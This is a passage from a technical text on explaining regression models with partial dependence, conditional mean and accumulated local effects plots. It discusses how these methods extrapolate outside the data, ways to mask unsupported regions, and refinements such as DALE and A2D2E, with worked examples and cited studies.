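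Another defence of PD is that it describes the fitted function correctly, including its bad predictions. The unreliable PD curves in Apley's second simulation were accurate averages of what the networks predicted, although they misrepresented how x₁ and x₂ affect the response. This kind of accuracy can be what an auditor needs. If an insurer's model gives a quote for any form a customer submits, someone may have to pay the price it predicts for an odd combination of inputs. But PD averages such prices with ordinary ones, which makes them hard to find. ICE curves and slices show them individually.

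Plots that follow the data have the opposite weakness. Molnar and colleagues point out that an M plot can show an effect for an input the model doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one it does use. Chen and colleagues showed the same problem with Shapley values. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it got a nonzero Shapley value when the calculation accounted for dependence. This would mislead someone checking the model's formula, but it could help someone checking for discrimination, because a model can depend on a sensitive characteristic through other inputs even after its developers have removed that characteristic.

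The wider debate is mostly about Shapley values. In the "interventional" version, the value for a set of inputs is their PD at the values in the row being explained. The "conditional" version instead averages predictions over rows with similar values of those inputs, as an M plot does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model at input combinations that don't occur in the data and can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large credit.

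Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data", and favor the former in most applications because the aim is usually to explain the model. In their gene experiment, the model from the original comparison tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group. When they replaced it with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated inputs, interventional values reflected the correlations in the data better. This suggests that an analyst who wants correlated inputs to share the credit can sometimes fit a regressor that spreads weight across them, and still use a method that describes the regressor faithfully.

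## Finding and marking the parts of a plot that the data do not support

A heat map can have parts with almost no data even if its two inputs are independent. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, so 1,000 rows give an average of only 2.5 per cell. If each row is equally likely to fall in any cell, independently of the other rows, about 33 cells will be empty and about 82 will contain a single row.

Skewed inputs leave bands of the map nearly empty. Suppose both inputs follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and few large ones. The largest of 1,000 values is typically about 7.5 times the mean. If the axes run that far, only about 24 rows are in the upper half of each axis. The software colours all 100 cells in the quarter of the map where both inputs are in their upper halves, even though that quarter contains, on average, less than one row.

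Kronseder tested how a gap in the data affects PD curves. With complete data and uncorrelated inputs, the curves of a random forest and a support vector machine followed the true effects. Kronseder then deleted every row in which both inputs were between 0 and 1.5. Both models' curves now deviated from the true effects, most visibly for the input with a curved effect. With the same gap and strongly correlated inputs, the curves were far from the true effects.

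### Tick marks, scatter plots and row counts

The simplest check is to draw a tick mark on the axis for each row of data, or a histogram under the curve. In the cervical cancer model of Inglis and colleagues, the PD curve for age mostly falls until 43 and then rises steeply, but few patients were older than 43. The curve for years of hormonal contraceptive use has a similar steep rise after eight years, but the data support it much better because quite a few patients had used contraceptives for that long.

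*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends this layout for clinicians, with the bars lined up under the curve. It quotes one comment praising the bars as a guide to where to trust the curve less. Two experts warned that users who don't know enough about AI might struggle to relate the two displays.

Tick marks on the axes of a heat map show which values of each input occur, but not which combinations. A scatter plot over the surface shows the combinations, although with many rows the points hide each other and the colours underneath. Counting the rows in each grid cell avoids this, but the counts depend on cell size. The same 1,000 rows average 2.5 per cell on a 20 by 20 grid and 10 per cell on a 10 by 10 grid. A large cell can also have plenty of rows in one corner and none in the rest.

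### Trimming and convex hulls

Many analysts cut each axis at inner quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. This works well for skewed inputs. In the exponential example, cutting only the top 5% of values removes about 60% of the axis.

However, trimming treats each input separately, so the trimmed map is still a rectangle. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9, it runs from −1.64 to 1.64 on both axes. Its top-left corner has a Mahalanobis distance of 7.4 from the centre of the data, not much less than the 8.9 at (2, −2). Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, call such areas "implied sample space", meaning that each input is within its sampled range but the combination is not in the sample.

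A convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points in the scatter plot, follows the data more closely. Inglis and colleagues hide the parts of their PD surfaces outside it. This removes the empty corners when the data form a diagonal strip, but the hull still includes any dents or holes in the data. Suppose no large house has a large garden, so that the data form an L with two arms 10 units long and 1 unit wide. The L has an area of 19 and its hull an area of 59.5, so 68% of the visible region has no data. One unusual row can also stretch the hull a long way.

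### Density and distance thresholds

A density threshold hides every point where the estimated density of the data is too low, so it can follow dents and holes in the region the data cover. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, explain that a fixed cutoff such as 0.001 has no consistent meaning, because densities depend on the units of measurement. For example, a density of 0.005 per square metre of floor area is above this cutoff, but the same density expressed per square foot is 0.00046, which is below it.

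Distance to the nearest training row is easier to compute. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a version for environmental maps that also works for the points of a response plot. They put the inputs on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a new point is then

distance to the nearest training row ÷ average distance between training rows.

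The threshold is the 95th percentile of the index across the training rows, with each row's index computed using only rows from other cross-validation folds as possible neighbours. This percentile was chosen from six candidates in 972 simulated mapping tasks, each with a random forest trained on 25 to 100 locations. The average prediction error was almost the same as the cross-validation error below the threshold and considerably higher above it. Another type of model or data might need a different percentile.

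The index can give a point near one isolated training row the same value as a point in a dense cluster. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, therefore also count the training rows within the threshold distance. In simulations reported in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) found that predictions tended to be better where this count was higher.

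The importance weights can also be unreliable, because Meyer and Pebesma obtained them by shuffling each input, and Hooker and Mentch showed that shuffling overstates the importance of correlated inputs.

Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With two independent standard normal inputs, the distance between two random rows has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9. With 100 inputs, the mean is 14.1 and the standard deviation 1.0, so all rows are about equally far apart. An error of four standard deviations in one input then raises a typical distance only from 14.1 to 14.7, which no threshold can reliably detect. The problem is smaller when the inputs are dependent, because they vary in fewer directions. Leaving out inputs the model hardly uses also helps, as does a separate check for known conflicts, such as bedrooms against floor area.

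### Comparing equally accurate models

These checks do not use the predictions. Another approach is to fit several models of different types, keep those with similar accuracy on held-out rows, and compare their surfaces. Where the surfaces differ greatly, the data do not determine what the prediction should be.

Zurell and colleagues simulated a species whose presence depended on temperature and woodland cover. Their 1,000 samples covered the full range of both inputs but not every combination. In the missing combinations, a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per input, continued the trend it had fitted. Boosted trees held the last fitted value constant and were wrong where woodland cover was high, especially at unusual temperatures. The test favored the additive model because the formula used to generate the data was also additive, and Zurell and colleagues do not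 recommend it in general.

They then fitted both types of model to real data on black grouse in Switzerland. The two maps of where the birds live now were similar, but the maps for 2100 under climate change differed substantially, mainly in places whose future conditions did not occur in the training data.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because similar models can make the same mistake. Meyer and Pebesma show that the spread of predictions among the trees of a random forest does not widen outside the range of the data, so it cannot be used to detect extrapolation there. Hooker and Mentch's forests likewise had a consistent bias in the empty corners, which refitting the same type of model would not reveal. Averaging can also hide disagreement, because two models' PD surfaces can match when one model predicts more than the other for half of the background rows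 and less for the other half. It is therefore better to compare the individual predictions before averaging.

*GRANITE* (2026) compares PD with the M plot to confirm that PD is extrapolating. This needs no second model, but the two averages can also differ when extrapolation does no harm, as they did for the additive toy regressor. A gap between them is therefore a reason to look for extrapolation but does not prove it.

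### Why a mask for the plotted pair is not enough

The scatter plots, counts and hulls described above use only the two plotted inputs, so they miss conflicts between those inputs and the background inputs. The following invented data describe 100 houses. Floor area and age are on the axes, and location is the background input.

| Area and age | City | Suburb | Country | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
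| Small, new | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Small, old | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Large, new | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Large, old | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| All | 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 |

Each of the four cells on the heat map has at least 20 houses, so a mask based on area and age would hide nothing. But every small, new house is in the city. To compute PD for that cell, which has the most data, the software also places small, new houses in the suburbs and the country, which together have 65% of the weight. A slice has a similar problem. Its anchor is the most common location, the suburbs, so in the same cell it shows the predicted price of a small, new suburban house, which doesn't exist.

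Suppose two regressors make identical predictions for all 100 houses, including a price of 300 (in thousands of dollars) for small, new houses in the city. For imaginary houses of the same kind, the first predicts 220 in the suburbs and 180 in the country, and the second predicts 150 and 100. Their PD values for the cell are

0.35 × 300 + 0.40 × 220 + 0.25 × 180 = 238 and

0.35 × 300 + 0.40 × 150 + 0.25 × 100 = 190.

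The whole difference of $48,000 comes from houses that are not in the data.

### Mapping the unsupported share

The remedy is to check the complete rows that the software gives to the regressor. At each grid point x_S, the unsupported share is

u(x_S) = (number of rows i for which (x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) is outside the joint support) ÷ n.

The joint support covers all the inputs, not just the plotted pair. To calculate the share, the analyst makes the same copies of the data as for PD, tests each copied row against a support rule, and records the proportion that fail. In the example, a combination counts as supported if at least five houses have it:

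| Area and age | Houses in the cell | Unsupported share for PD | Slice at suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, new | 30 | 65% | Unsupported |
| Small, old | 20 | 0% | Supported |
| Large, new | 25 | 35% | Supported |
| Large, old | 25 | 35% | Supported |

The cell with the most houses has the lowest share of supported points and the cell with the fewest has the highest, so judging support by row counts alone would mislead the reader. A slice holds the other inputs at one set of values, so each of its points is either supported or not.

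With numeric inputs, the rule can be Meyer and Pebesma's distance threshold. For 400 grid points and 1,000 rows, this requires testing 400,000 copied rows, each against the 1,000 real ones. Copying only a random sample of 100 rows cuts the work by 90%. Because the threshold is a 95th percentile, about 5% of the real rows also fail the test, so a similar share among the copied rows is no cause for concern. Repeating the map with a stricter and a looser threshold shows which parts change.

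The clearest display is a second heat map of u on the same axes. Fading the colours as u increases saves space, but on a scale with a pale middle colour, a faded extreme value can look like a value near the middle. Hatching avoids this. u measures how much of the average is extrapolated, not how wrong the average is. The plot of an additive regressor can have the right shape even where u is high, so a high u matters most where accurate models also disagree.

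Bao and Schomaker independently define a measure of this kind for one plotted input, called the non-overlap ratio. For each row, they estimate the distribution of the plotted input given the row's background values, and keep the most likely values that together have 95% of the probability. The ratio at a plotted value is the share of rows whose kept values exclude it. They applied it to 83 children with HIV to study how the concentration of the drug efavirenz in the blood affects the risk that treatment fails. The ratio was close to zero between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L and rose on both sides. Keeping 90% or 99% of the probability instead gave similar ratios in the middle of the range.

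This rule adapts to the units of measurement, but it measures how unusual a value is, not how many rows support it. In a data set with a million rows, thousands of rows could support the 5% of values it excludes. The result also depends on how well the analyst estimates the conditional distribution.

In the house example, leaving the unsupported rows out of the average would mix the effect of area with the effect of location. The average for small, new houses would include only the city, while the average for large houses would include only suburbs and the country. Bao and Schomaker tried a similar trimmed curve and found it unstable where many rows lacked support. They preferred to move each unsupported row to the nearest plotted value that is realistic for it. This was more stable in their simulations, but the height of the curve at 5 mg/L then partly reflects children whose concentration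 was set lower. Showing the share leaves the original average unchanged and lets the reader judge it.

### Response curves in ecology

Ecologists met these problems early because they often use models of where a species lives to predict its range in new places or a future climate. Some of their software produced only maps, with little information on the fitted relationships. In *The evaluation strip* (2005), Elith, Ferrier and colleagues proposed a way around this that works with any model. The analyst adds a strip of artificial locations to the map data, along which one input runs from low to high or two inputs vary together. After the software has made predictions for the whole map, the analyst cuts out the strip and plots its predictions. Elith and colleagues demonstrated the technique with five modelling methods and an Australian tree species.

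An evaluation strip is a slice, and the original version holds the other inputs at their means. According to a help page on RDocumentation, a later version can also use the median, minimum or maximum, and it sets categorical inputs to their most common category. The method ignores interactions, according to the same page. Another function derived from it, *ecospat.ESM.responsePlot*, documented by Breiner, draws a grey curve for each algorithm and a red one for their combination. This makes disagreement between models easy to see, but only at one setting of the other inputs.

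Zurell and colleagues' inflated response curves show the response to one input while every other input is set to its minimum, lower quartile, median, mean, upper quartile or maximum, in all possible combinations. Lek's profile method moves the other inputs together, so it never combines a high value of one with a low value of another. Using all the combinations can produce too many curves to plot. The black grouse model has six inputs, so each plot could have 6⁵ = 7,776 curves, and Zurell and colleagues drew a spread-out sample of 150.

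Many of these combinations are unrealistic, but the plot shows combinations found in the data as solid light lines and new ones as dotted dark lines. The software divides each input's range into bins, five by default, and treats a combination as found in the data if at least one training row falls in the same bin as that combination on every input. The curves showed differences between the two grouse models, particularly at high temperatures, that ordinary response curves had not shown.

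The number of bins is another arbitrary threshold. With one bin per input, the check only compares each value with that input's range in the data. With five bins per input and six inputs, there are 15,625 cells, and 1,000 rows can occupy at most 6.4% of them. With ten inputs there are nearly ten million cells, so almost any new combination would count as unsupported.

### Errors where data are plentiful

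A curve can be implausible even where data are plentiful. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a prostate cancer model trained on 68,345 cases. Clinical experience suggests that predicted survival should fall steadily as the tumour stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen or the secondary Gleason pattern (a grade for the cancer cells) rises. Instead, the PD curves both rose and fell, where cases were common as well as where they were rare. A second model, trained with constraints based on clinical experience, had the same accuracy score, so the score gave no reason to prefer either set of curves. A developer can also build a model whose PD plots look harmless while its behaviour on real data is not, so a reassuring plot does not prove that a model is sound.

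## Averaging over similar rows: conditional means and accumulated local effects

PD extrapolates because it combines each plotted value with the background values of every row. The simplest way to avoid this is to use only the rows whose plotted input is already close to that value. The result is the conditional mean plot, or M plot:

M(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C) | X_S = x_S] ≈ (1/n(x_S)) Σᵢ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

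where the sum runs over the n(x_S) rows near x_S. Apley calls this estimate crude, since analysts typically use a smoother that gives closer rows more weight. Smoothing doesn't solve the main problem, though, which shows up in the earlier table of 100 houses. With f = 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms, the two averages are:

| Area | Mean bedrooms at this area | M plot | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 1.13 | 111.3 | 126.8 |
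| 100 m² | 2.60 | 226.0 | 226.8 |
| 200 m² | 4.33 | 443.3 | 426.8 |

The M plot rises by 332 and PD by 300. As before, the extra 32 comes from bedrooms.

Statisticians know this problem from ordinary regression as omitted variable bias. A regression of price on area alone gives area a coefficient that includes part of the effect of bedrooms. When inputs are strongly dependent, M plots can hardly distinguish one from another. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, both M plots for f = x₁ + x₂ have a slope of 1.9. For f = 2x₁, which doesn't use x₂, the slopes are 2 for x₁ and 1.8 for x₂.

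An M plot is still the right plot for finding the regressor's average prediction for houses of 200 square metres, but it can't show how much of that prediction is due to their size.

### Averaging changes instead of predictions

Accumulated local effects (ALE) also use only similar rows, but they average changes in the prediction. Suppose the software predicts the price of a three-bedroom house at 90 square metres and again at 110. The bedrooms add 30 to both predictions, so that amount cancels in the difference, which is 40. The calculation for one plotted input has five steps.

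1. Divide the axis into K intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K. Apley places them at quantiles, so that every interval has about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, compute f twice, with the plotted input at the upper and lower boundaries of the row's own interval. Keep the row's background values.
3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one, and average these differences within each interval. This average is the local effect.
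4. Add up the local effects from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, the curve before centring is

g(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)],

where k runs over the intervals up to the one containing x, and i over the nₖ rows in interval k. The centred curve is ALE(x) = g(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ). As the intervals become narrower, and if f is smooth, g approaches

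∫ E[∂f/∂x_S | X_S = z] dz,

with the integral running from the lowest value of the plotted input to x. The expectation is the average slope of f among rows at z.

Four rows are enough to show how this differs from PD. Let f = x₁ × x₂, with two rows in each interval of x₁:

| Interval of x₁ | x₂ in its rows | Changes in prediction | Local effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1] | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
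| (1, 2] | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |

Before centring, the ALE curve is therefore 0, 0.5 and 2 at x₁ = 0, 1 and 2. Two rows have a running total of 0.5 and two have 2, so centring subtracts 1.25 from every point. The mean and the median of x₂ are both 1, so PD and the median slice are 0, 1 and 2.

All three curves rise by 2 in total, but only the ALE curve bends. In the interval from 0 to 1, PD averages the slopes of all four rows, including two whose x₁ is above 1, while ALE leaves those two out. If the rows are at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.5, the M plot rises from 0.25 to 2.25 between those points, while ALE and PD both rise by 1. The M plot rises more because it includes the effect of the increase in x₂.

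If f is additive in the plotted input, ALE recovers the shape of that input's term exactly, however strong the dependence. For a product, ALE recovers the shape only if the inputs are independent, as the bent curve in this example shows. PD recovers the straight line whether or not the inputs are independent, but Apley doubts that this is desirable when they are dependent.

Categories need an extra step because ALE subtracts predictions for neighbouring values, and locations such as city, suburb and country have no numerical order. Apley's R package, ALEPlot, compares the distributions of the other inputs in each pair of categories, adds up the differences, and orders the categories so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. If city and country houses each resemble suburban houses more than they resemble each other, the order is city, suburb, country. The software then never has to change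 a flat's location directly from city to country, as it would if the categories were in alphabetical order. The curve can change with the order, so a reviewer should check which order the software used.

On real data, ALE and PD can disagree about the direction of an effect. Apley trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington. In the ALE plot, predicted rentals rise with the "feels like" temperature up to about 26°C and then fall. In the PD plot for the same network, they keep rising above 40°C. Apley considers the ALE curve much closer to common sense, and few people would choose to cycle in such heat. But common sense about hot days concerns both the "feels like" and measured temperatures rising together, while both plots hold the measured temperature fixed. This comparison is therefore a weaker test than Apley's two simulations.

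### The second-order plot shows only the interaction

For two plotted inputs, the intervals form a grid of cells. For each row, the software computes f at the four corners of the row's cell and takes the same interaction contrast used earlier to read heat maps:

Δ = [f(zₖ, wₘ, x_C) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ, x_C)] − [f(zₖ, wₘ₋₁, x_C) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ₋₁, x_C)],

where z and w are the boundaries on the two axes. With f = 2 × area + 0.1 × area × bedrooms and a cell from 100 to 120 square metres and from two to three bedrooms, this is (276 − 230) − (264 − 220) = 2. The term 2 × area has cancelled.

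The software averages Δ over the rows in each cell and adds up the averages over all cells to the left of and below each point. The resulting surface, h, still contains separate effects of the two inputs, because the sums start from one corner of the grid. For example, if f = x₁ × x₂ and the grid starts at zero, h equals x₁ × x₂, which rises with x₁ at every positive x₂. To remove these effects, the software treats h as if it were a fitted function, computes its first-order ALE curve for each input, and subtracts both. Then it centres the result:

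g(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁, x₂) − g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂),

ALE₁₂(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁, x₂) − mean of g over the rows,

where g₁ and g₂ are the uncentred ALE curves of h.

The finished heat map shows only the interaction. This is its most important difference from a PD surface, which also includes the two inputs' separate effects. If f is additive, the second-order ALE map is blank even when both inputs have large effects, and a reader used to PD surfaces could easily conclude that neither input matters. The analyst can add back the mean prediction and the two first-order curves to get a surface that can be read like a PD surface.

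Apley's bicycle model shows how a map of only the interaction can confuse a reader. The interaction between the hour and the weather ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide as the range of the weather's own effect. Around midnight, the interaction rises as the weather gets worse. But once Apley adds the separate effects of the hour and the weather, worse weather reduces predicted rentals at every hour, though by less at midnight than in the rush hours. The title or legend should therefore state whether the map includes the separate effects.

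### Empty cells

A first-order plot with quantile intervals has rows in every interval, but a two-variable grid can have empty cells. With 40 intervals on each axis, the grid has 1,600 cells, so 1,000 rows leave at least 600 empty. If the inputs are strongly dependent, most of the empty cells are in the corners.

An empty cell has no Δ to average, but the sums for other points may include that cell, so the software has to fill in a value. ALEPlot uses the average from the nearest non-empty cells, weighted by the number of rows in each. It uses ten cells, or fewer if the nearest few already contain a tenth of the data. An earlier version of Apley's paper described copying the value from the single nearest cell instead.

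Apley concedes that these substituted values are somewhat arbitrary, but they may do little harm where there are data. Apley sketches a proof that the value in an empty cell outside the convex hull of the data has no effect on the surface inside the hull. The result doesn't cover empty cells inside the hull. In the earlier L-shaped example, the values substituted in such cells can change the surface over cells that contain rows.

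The colour in an empty cell reflects interactions measured elsewhere, so a pattern that continues smoothly into an empty corner is not evidence about that corner. ALEPlot can mark empty cells with black rectangles, and it makes sense to leave that option on. The rectangles don't mark cells with a single row, which are scarcely more reliable.

### What ALE costs

ALE takes two predictions per row for a curve and four per row for a surface, whatever the number of intervals. PD takes K and K² per row:

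| | ALE | PD with K grid values per axis | Ratio at K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 2n | K × n | 25 |
| Surface | 4n | K² × n | 625 |

The surface in the earlier example took four million predictions with PD but takes 40,000 with ALE. On a laptop, with K = 100, Apley's ALE plots for the bicycle model took less than a second each. The PD curves took about five seconds and the PD surfaces about eight minutes.

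These ratios assume that PD uses every row, but it often doesn't need to. A PD curve with 50 grid values and a random sample of 100 rows takes 5,000 predictions, fewer than the 20,000 that ALE needs for all 10,000 rows. ALE has less room to reduce the number of rows because each local effect uses only the rows in one interval. With 50 intervals, a sample of 100 rows leaves two per interval. For boosted trees, the exact PD algorithms described earlier also remove much of the difference in computation. ALE's speed matters most for surfaces from slow regressors that have no such shortcut.

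### The product of two correlated inputs

The earlier example, f = x₁ × x₂, has a flat PD curve and a curved ALE curve, which can both be calculated exactly if the inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The PD curves for x₁ and x₂ are zero everywhere because each input has mean zero.

For ALE, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂. Among rows with x₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz. Adding up these slopes gives

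∫ ρz dz = ρx₁²/2 + constant.

The mean of x₁² is 1, so centring gives

ALE₁(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2,

and the curve for x₂ has the same form.

For the interaction, Δ in a small cell is the product of the cell's width and height. Starting the sums at a point (a, a) gives

h = (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a) = x₁x₂ − ax₁ − ax₂ + a².

The first-order ALE of h for x₁ is ρx₁²/2 − ax₁, apart from a constant, and the one for x₂ is ρx₂²/2 − ax₂. After subtracting both, the terms with a disappear apart from a constant. What remains is

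ALE₁₂(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂²)/2.

No further constant is needed, because x₁x₂ and the term subtracted from it both have mean ρ. Apley gives the same formulas. The mean prediction ρ, the two curves and the interaction must add up to f, and they do so only if the factor of one half is included.

At a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve for x₁ is a parabola that rises from −0.45 at x₁ = 0 to 1.35 at x₁ = ±2. The centred M plot is ρ(x₁² − 1), exactly twice the ALE curve, because it also includes the change in the prediction caused by x₂ moving with x₁.

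The ALE interaction map for a pure product is nearly blank if the analyst hides the empty corners. Its value is only 0.4 at (2, 2), where the data are, but −7.6 at the empty corner (2, −2). Over the data, the interaction part has a standard deviation of 1 − ρ², or 0.19, compared with 1.35 for f itself.

The calculation is correct. When x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, x₁x₂ is almost the same as (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which is additive, and no method can separate the two functions well using only rows from that strip. A faint ALE map for two strongly dependent inputs can therefore mean either that f is additive or that it contains an interaction that is barely visible in the data. A PD surface for these two inputs would show the product clearly, including in the corners where nobody has checked the regressor.

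### Objections to ALE and Apley's replies

Grömping's objection to curved ALE plots applies to this parabola, since x₁ × x₂ is a straight line in x₁ at any fixed x₂. Apley replies that the analyst must also look at the interaction. That is good advice, but the interaction plot may not help much either, since it is nearly blank at a correlation of 0.9. It is safer to check whether a bend in an ALE curve also appears in the ICE curves. In this example every ICE curve is straight, so the bend comes from averaging over different rows at different values of x₁.

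ALE has the same cancellation problem as PD. In the example from Goldstein and colleagues, every interval of X₂ contains about as many rows whose predictions rise with X₂ as rows whose predictions fall, so the ALE curve is also flat. Restricting the average to similar rows helps only if the rows that differ in slope also differ in the plotted input.

The intervals can also cause problems, because wide ones require large steps and narrow ones contain few rows. Apley says the number of intervals, K, should usually be much larger than 5, and used 100 for the bicycle data, but offers no rule for choosing it. In *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, Chang and Chang (2025) measured ALE's error with different numbers of intervals. Their test function is mild where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1.2 and grows very quickly elsewhere. They used 1,000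 rows, with x₁ between 0 and 10 and x₂ close to x₁, and evaluated the true function directly, so there was no model error. ALE's average error was 80 with one interval, 10 with five, and about 5 with ten or more.

With a single interval, ALE moves every row to x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 10. A row in which both inputs equal 5 becomes (0, 5) and (10, 5), both far from the data. So ALE only approximately avoids extrapolation. It moves a row no farther than the width of its interval, but quantile intervals are widest where the data are sparse. Suppose the earlier mansion example has 99 ordinary houses and 20 quantile intervals. The last interval then contains the mansion and four ordinary houses. To compute the local effect in that interval, the software enlarges all four to 1,000 square metres without changing their number of bedrooms. Tick marks on the axis at the interval boundaries would show readers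 where such large moves occur.

In a 2026 paper on neural networks, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez similarly object that adding up differences accumulates numerical errors and that the curves are sensitive where the slope of f changes suddenly. Apley had considered plotting the local effects without adding them up, but advised against it for interaction plots because trees predict in jumps, which subtraction exaggerates and summing tends to smooth out. However, summing also means that an error in one interval shifts every later part of the curve, so a slope in the middle of an ALE plot is more trustworthy than the difference in height between its two ends.

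This leads to the most common misreading, which Apley warns about. An ALE curve for x₂ doesn't show what would happen to one row if x₂ moved along the whole axis and x₁ stayed fixed, even if f is additive. In Apley's simulations, the data form a narrow diagonal strip, so such a change would take the row far outside the data, where neither the regressor nor the plot gives reliable information about the response.

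The slope of the curve at a given value of x₂ is the average change in the prediction per unit increase in x₂, among rows with x₂ near that value. Apley defends joining these local effects into one curve on the grounds that the shape is easier to see and that, for an additive f, the curve is correct. If f has interactions, different parts of the curve describe different groups of rows. In the four-row example, the rise of 0.5 comes from the two rows with low x₂, and the rise of 1.5 comes from the other two, with high x₂.

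### Smaller steps and better slopes

Several refinements separate the size of the step from the width of the interval. DALE, short for differential accumulated local effects, computes the derivative of f at each actual row, averages the derivatives within an interval and multiplies the average by the interval's width. It therefore evaluates the regressor only at rows in the data. But f must have a useful derivative. A regression tree's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so its DALE curve is flat. RHALE, an extension of DALE, automatically chooses intervals of varying width and shows how much the local effects vary within each, which can reveal the cancellation described above.

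Chang and Chang's method, A2D2E, estimates slopes without derivatives. It places a small cube around each row, with one dimension per input, and computes f at every corner. The slope for one input is the average prediction on the cube's upper face minus the average on its lower face, divided by the edge length. If f is close to linear within the cube, these corners give the most precise estimates under a standard criterion from experimental design. The remaining steps match DALE's.

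In the test with the rapidly growing function, the average errors were:

| Number of intervals | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.97 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 10.03 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

Small steps clearly prevent the large errors that occur with wide intervals. At 40 intervals, all three methods perform equally well, but DALE and A2D2E do worse than they did at five. Each interval then has only about 25 rows on average, and the slopes in this example vary greatly from row to row. The differences between A2D2E and DALE are far smaller than the reported margins of error, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

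In a second experiment, Chang and Chang fitted nearest-neighbour regressors, which predict by averaging the closest training rows, to noisy data from six additive functions. They tested each function with independent inputs and with two levels of dependence between inputs, giving 18 cases. A2D2E had a lower error than ALE in all 18. DALE did badly in most of them, probably because nearest-neighbour predictions hardly change over very small distances.

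In this experiment, PD was the most accurate method for all six functions when the inputs were independent. With dependent inputs, it still beat ordinary ALE in five of the 12 cases and was the most accurate method in three. Even the level Chang and Chang call "low" dependence implies a correlation of about 0.94 between the first input and each of the others. Extrapolation biases PD, but PD also averages over every row, and with a few hundred noisy rows the extra precision can outweigh the bias.

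All six functions are additive because, as Chang and Chang point out, there is no reliable benchmark for functions with interactions. For such functions, the methods define the correct curve differently. The experiment also uses at most eight inputs. The number of corners doubles with each added input, so A2D2E needs 256 predictions per row for eight inputs and more than a million for 20, although the same predictions can be used for every input's curve. Chang and Chang describe ALE as competitive and less computationally demanding when neither the data nor the regressor makes extrapolation a serious risk.

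### Importance scores from local effects

An analyst with many inputs may want to rank them before plotting any. Borgonovo and colleagues derive two scores for this from the differences that ALE already computes, so the scores require no new predictions. The first is half the average squared difference between the predictions at the two ends of each row's interval. The second is the average squared slope over those intervals, multiplied by the ratio of the input's variance to the response's variance.

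The difference-based score depends heavily on the grid. For a linear f with equal intervals, halving the width of every interval divides the score by four. In the ten-input test described earlier, with two inputs correlated at 0.9, this score's values and ranking were both far from the truth. Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation still affects it. The slope-based score gave the two correlated inputs the same importance as three independent inputs with equal weights.

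Whether that result is right depends on what "important" means. Borgonovo and colleagues measure the information that an input provides and the others don't. By that standard, the true importance of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because either input can largely replace the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that this drop understates how strongly the input affects the prediction. For f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with standard normal inputs, it proposes an importance of β₁² for x₁ at any correlation.

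Its own score adds up the local effects along many separate paths through the data instead of averaging them first. This gives a collection of curves for each input, and the score is the variance over all of them, so rising and falling curves don't cancel. The score is at least as large as one based on the average effect alone, and the gap between them indicates interactions. In the paper's simulations and real examples, the rankings closely matched permutation and Shapley rankings when the regressor extrapolated reliably, and took a fraction of the computation. When it extrapolated badly, the new rankings were closer to reasonable definitions of the truth. They were also more consistent between repetitions with small training samples.

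### Splitting the whole function when inputs are dependent

ALE's first-order curves, second-order surfaces and higher-order terms add up exactly to f. The older functional ANOVA methods also split a function into a constant, one part for each input, one for each pair, and so on. The usual version requires independent inputs. In 2007 Giles Hooker generalised it to dependent inputs by weighting each point by the density of the data there, so that predictions in empty regions have little or no effect. His version also requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with the separate effects of the inputs it involves.

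For f = x₁ × x₂ with correlation ρ, these conditions give a separate effect for x₁ of

ρ(x₁² − 1)/(1 + ρ²).

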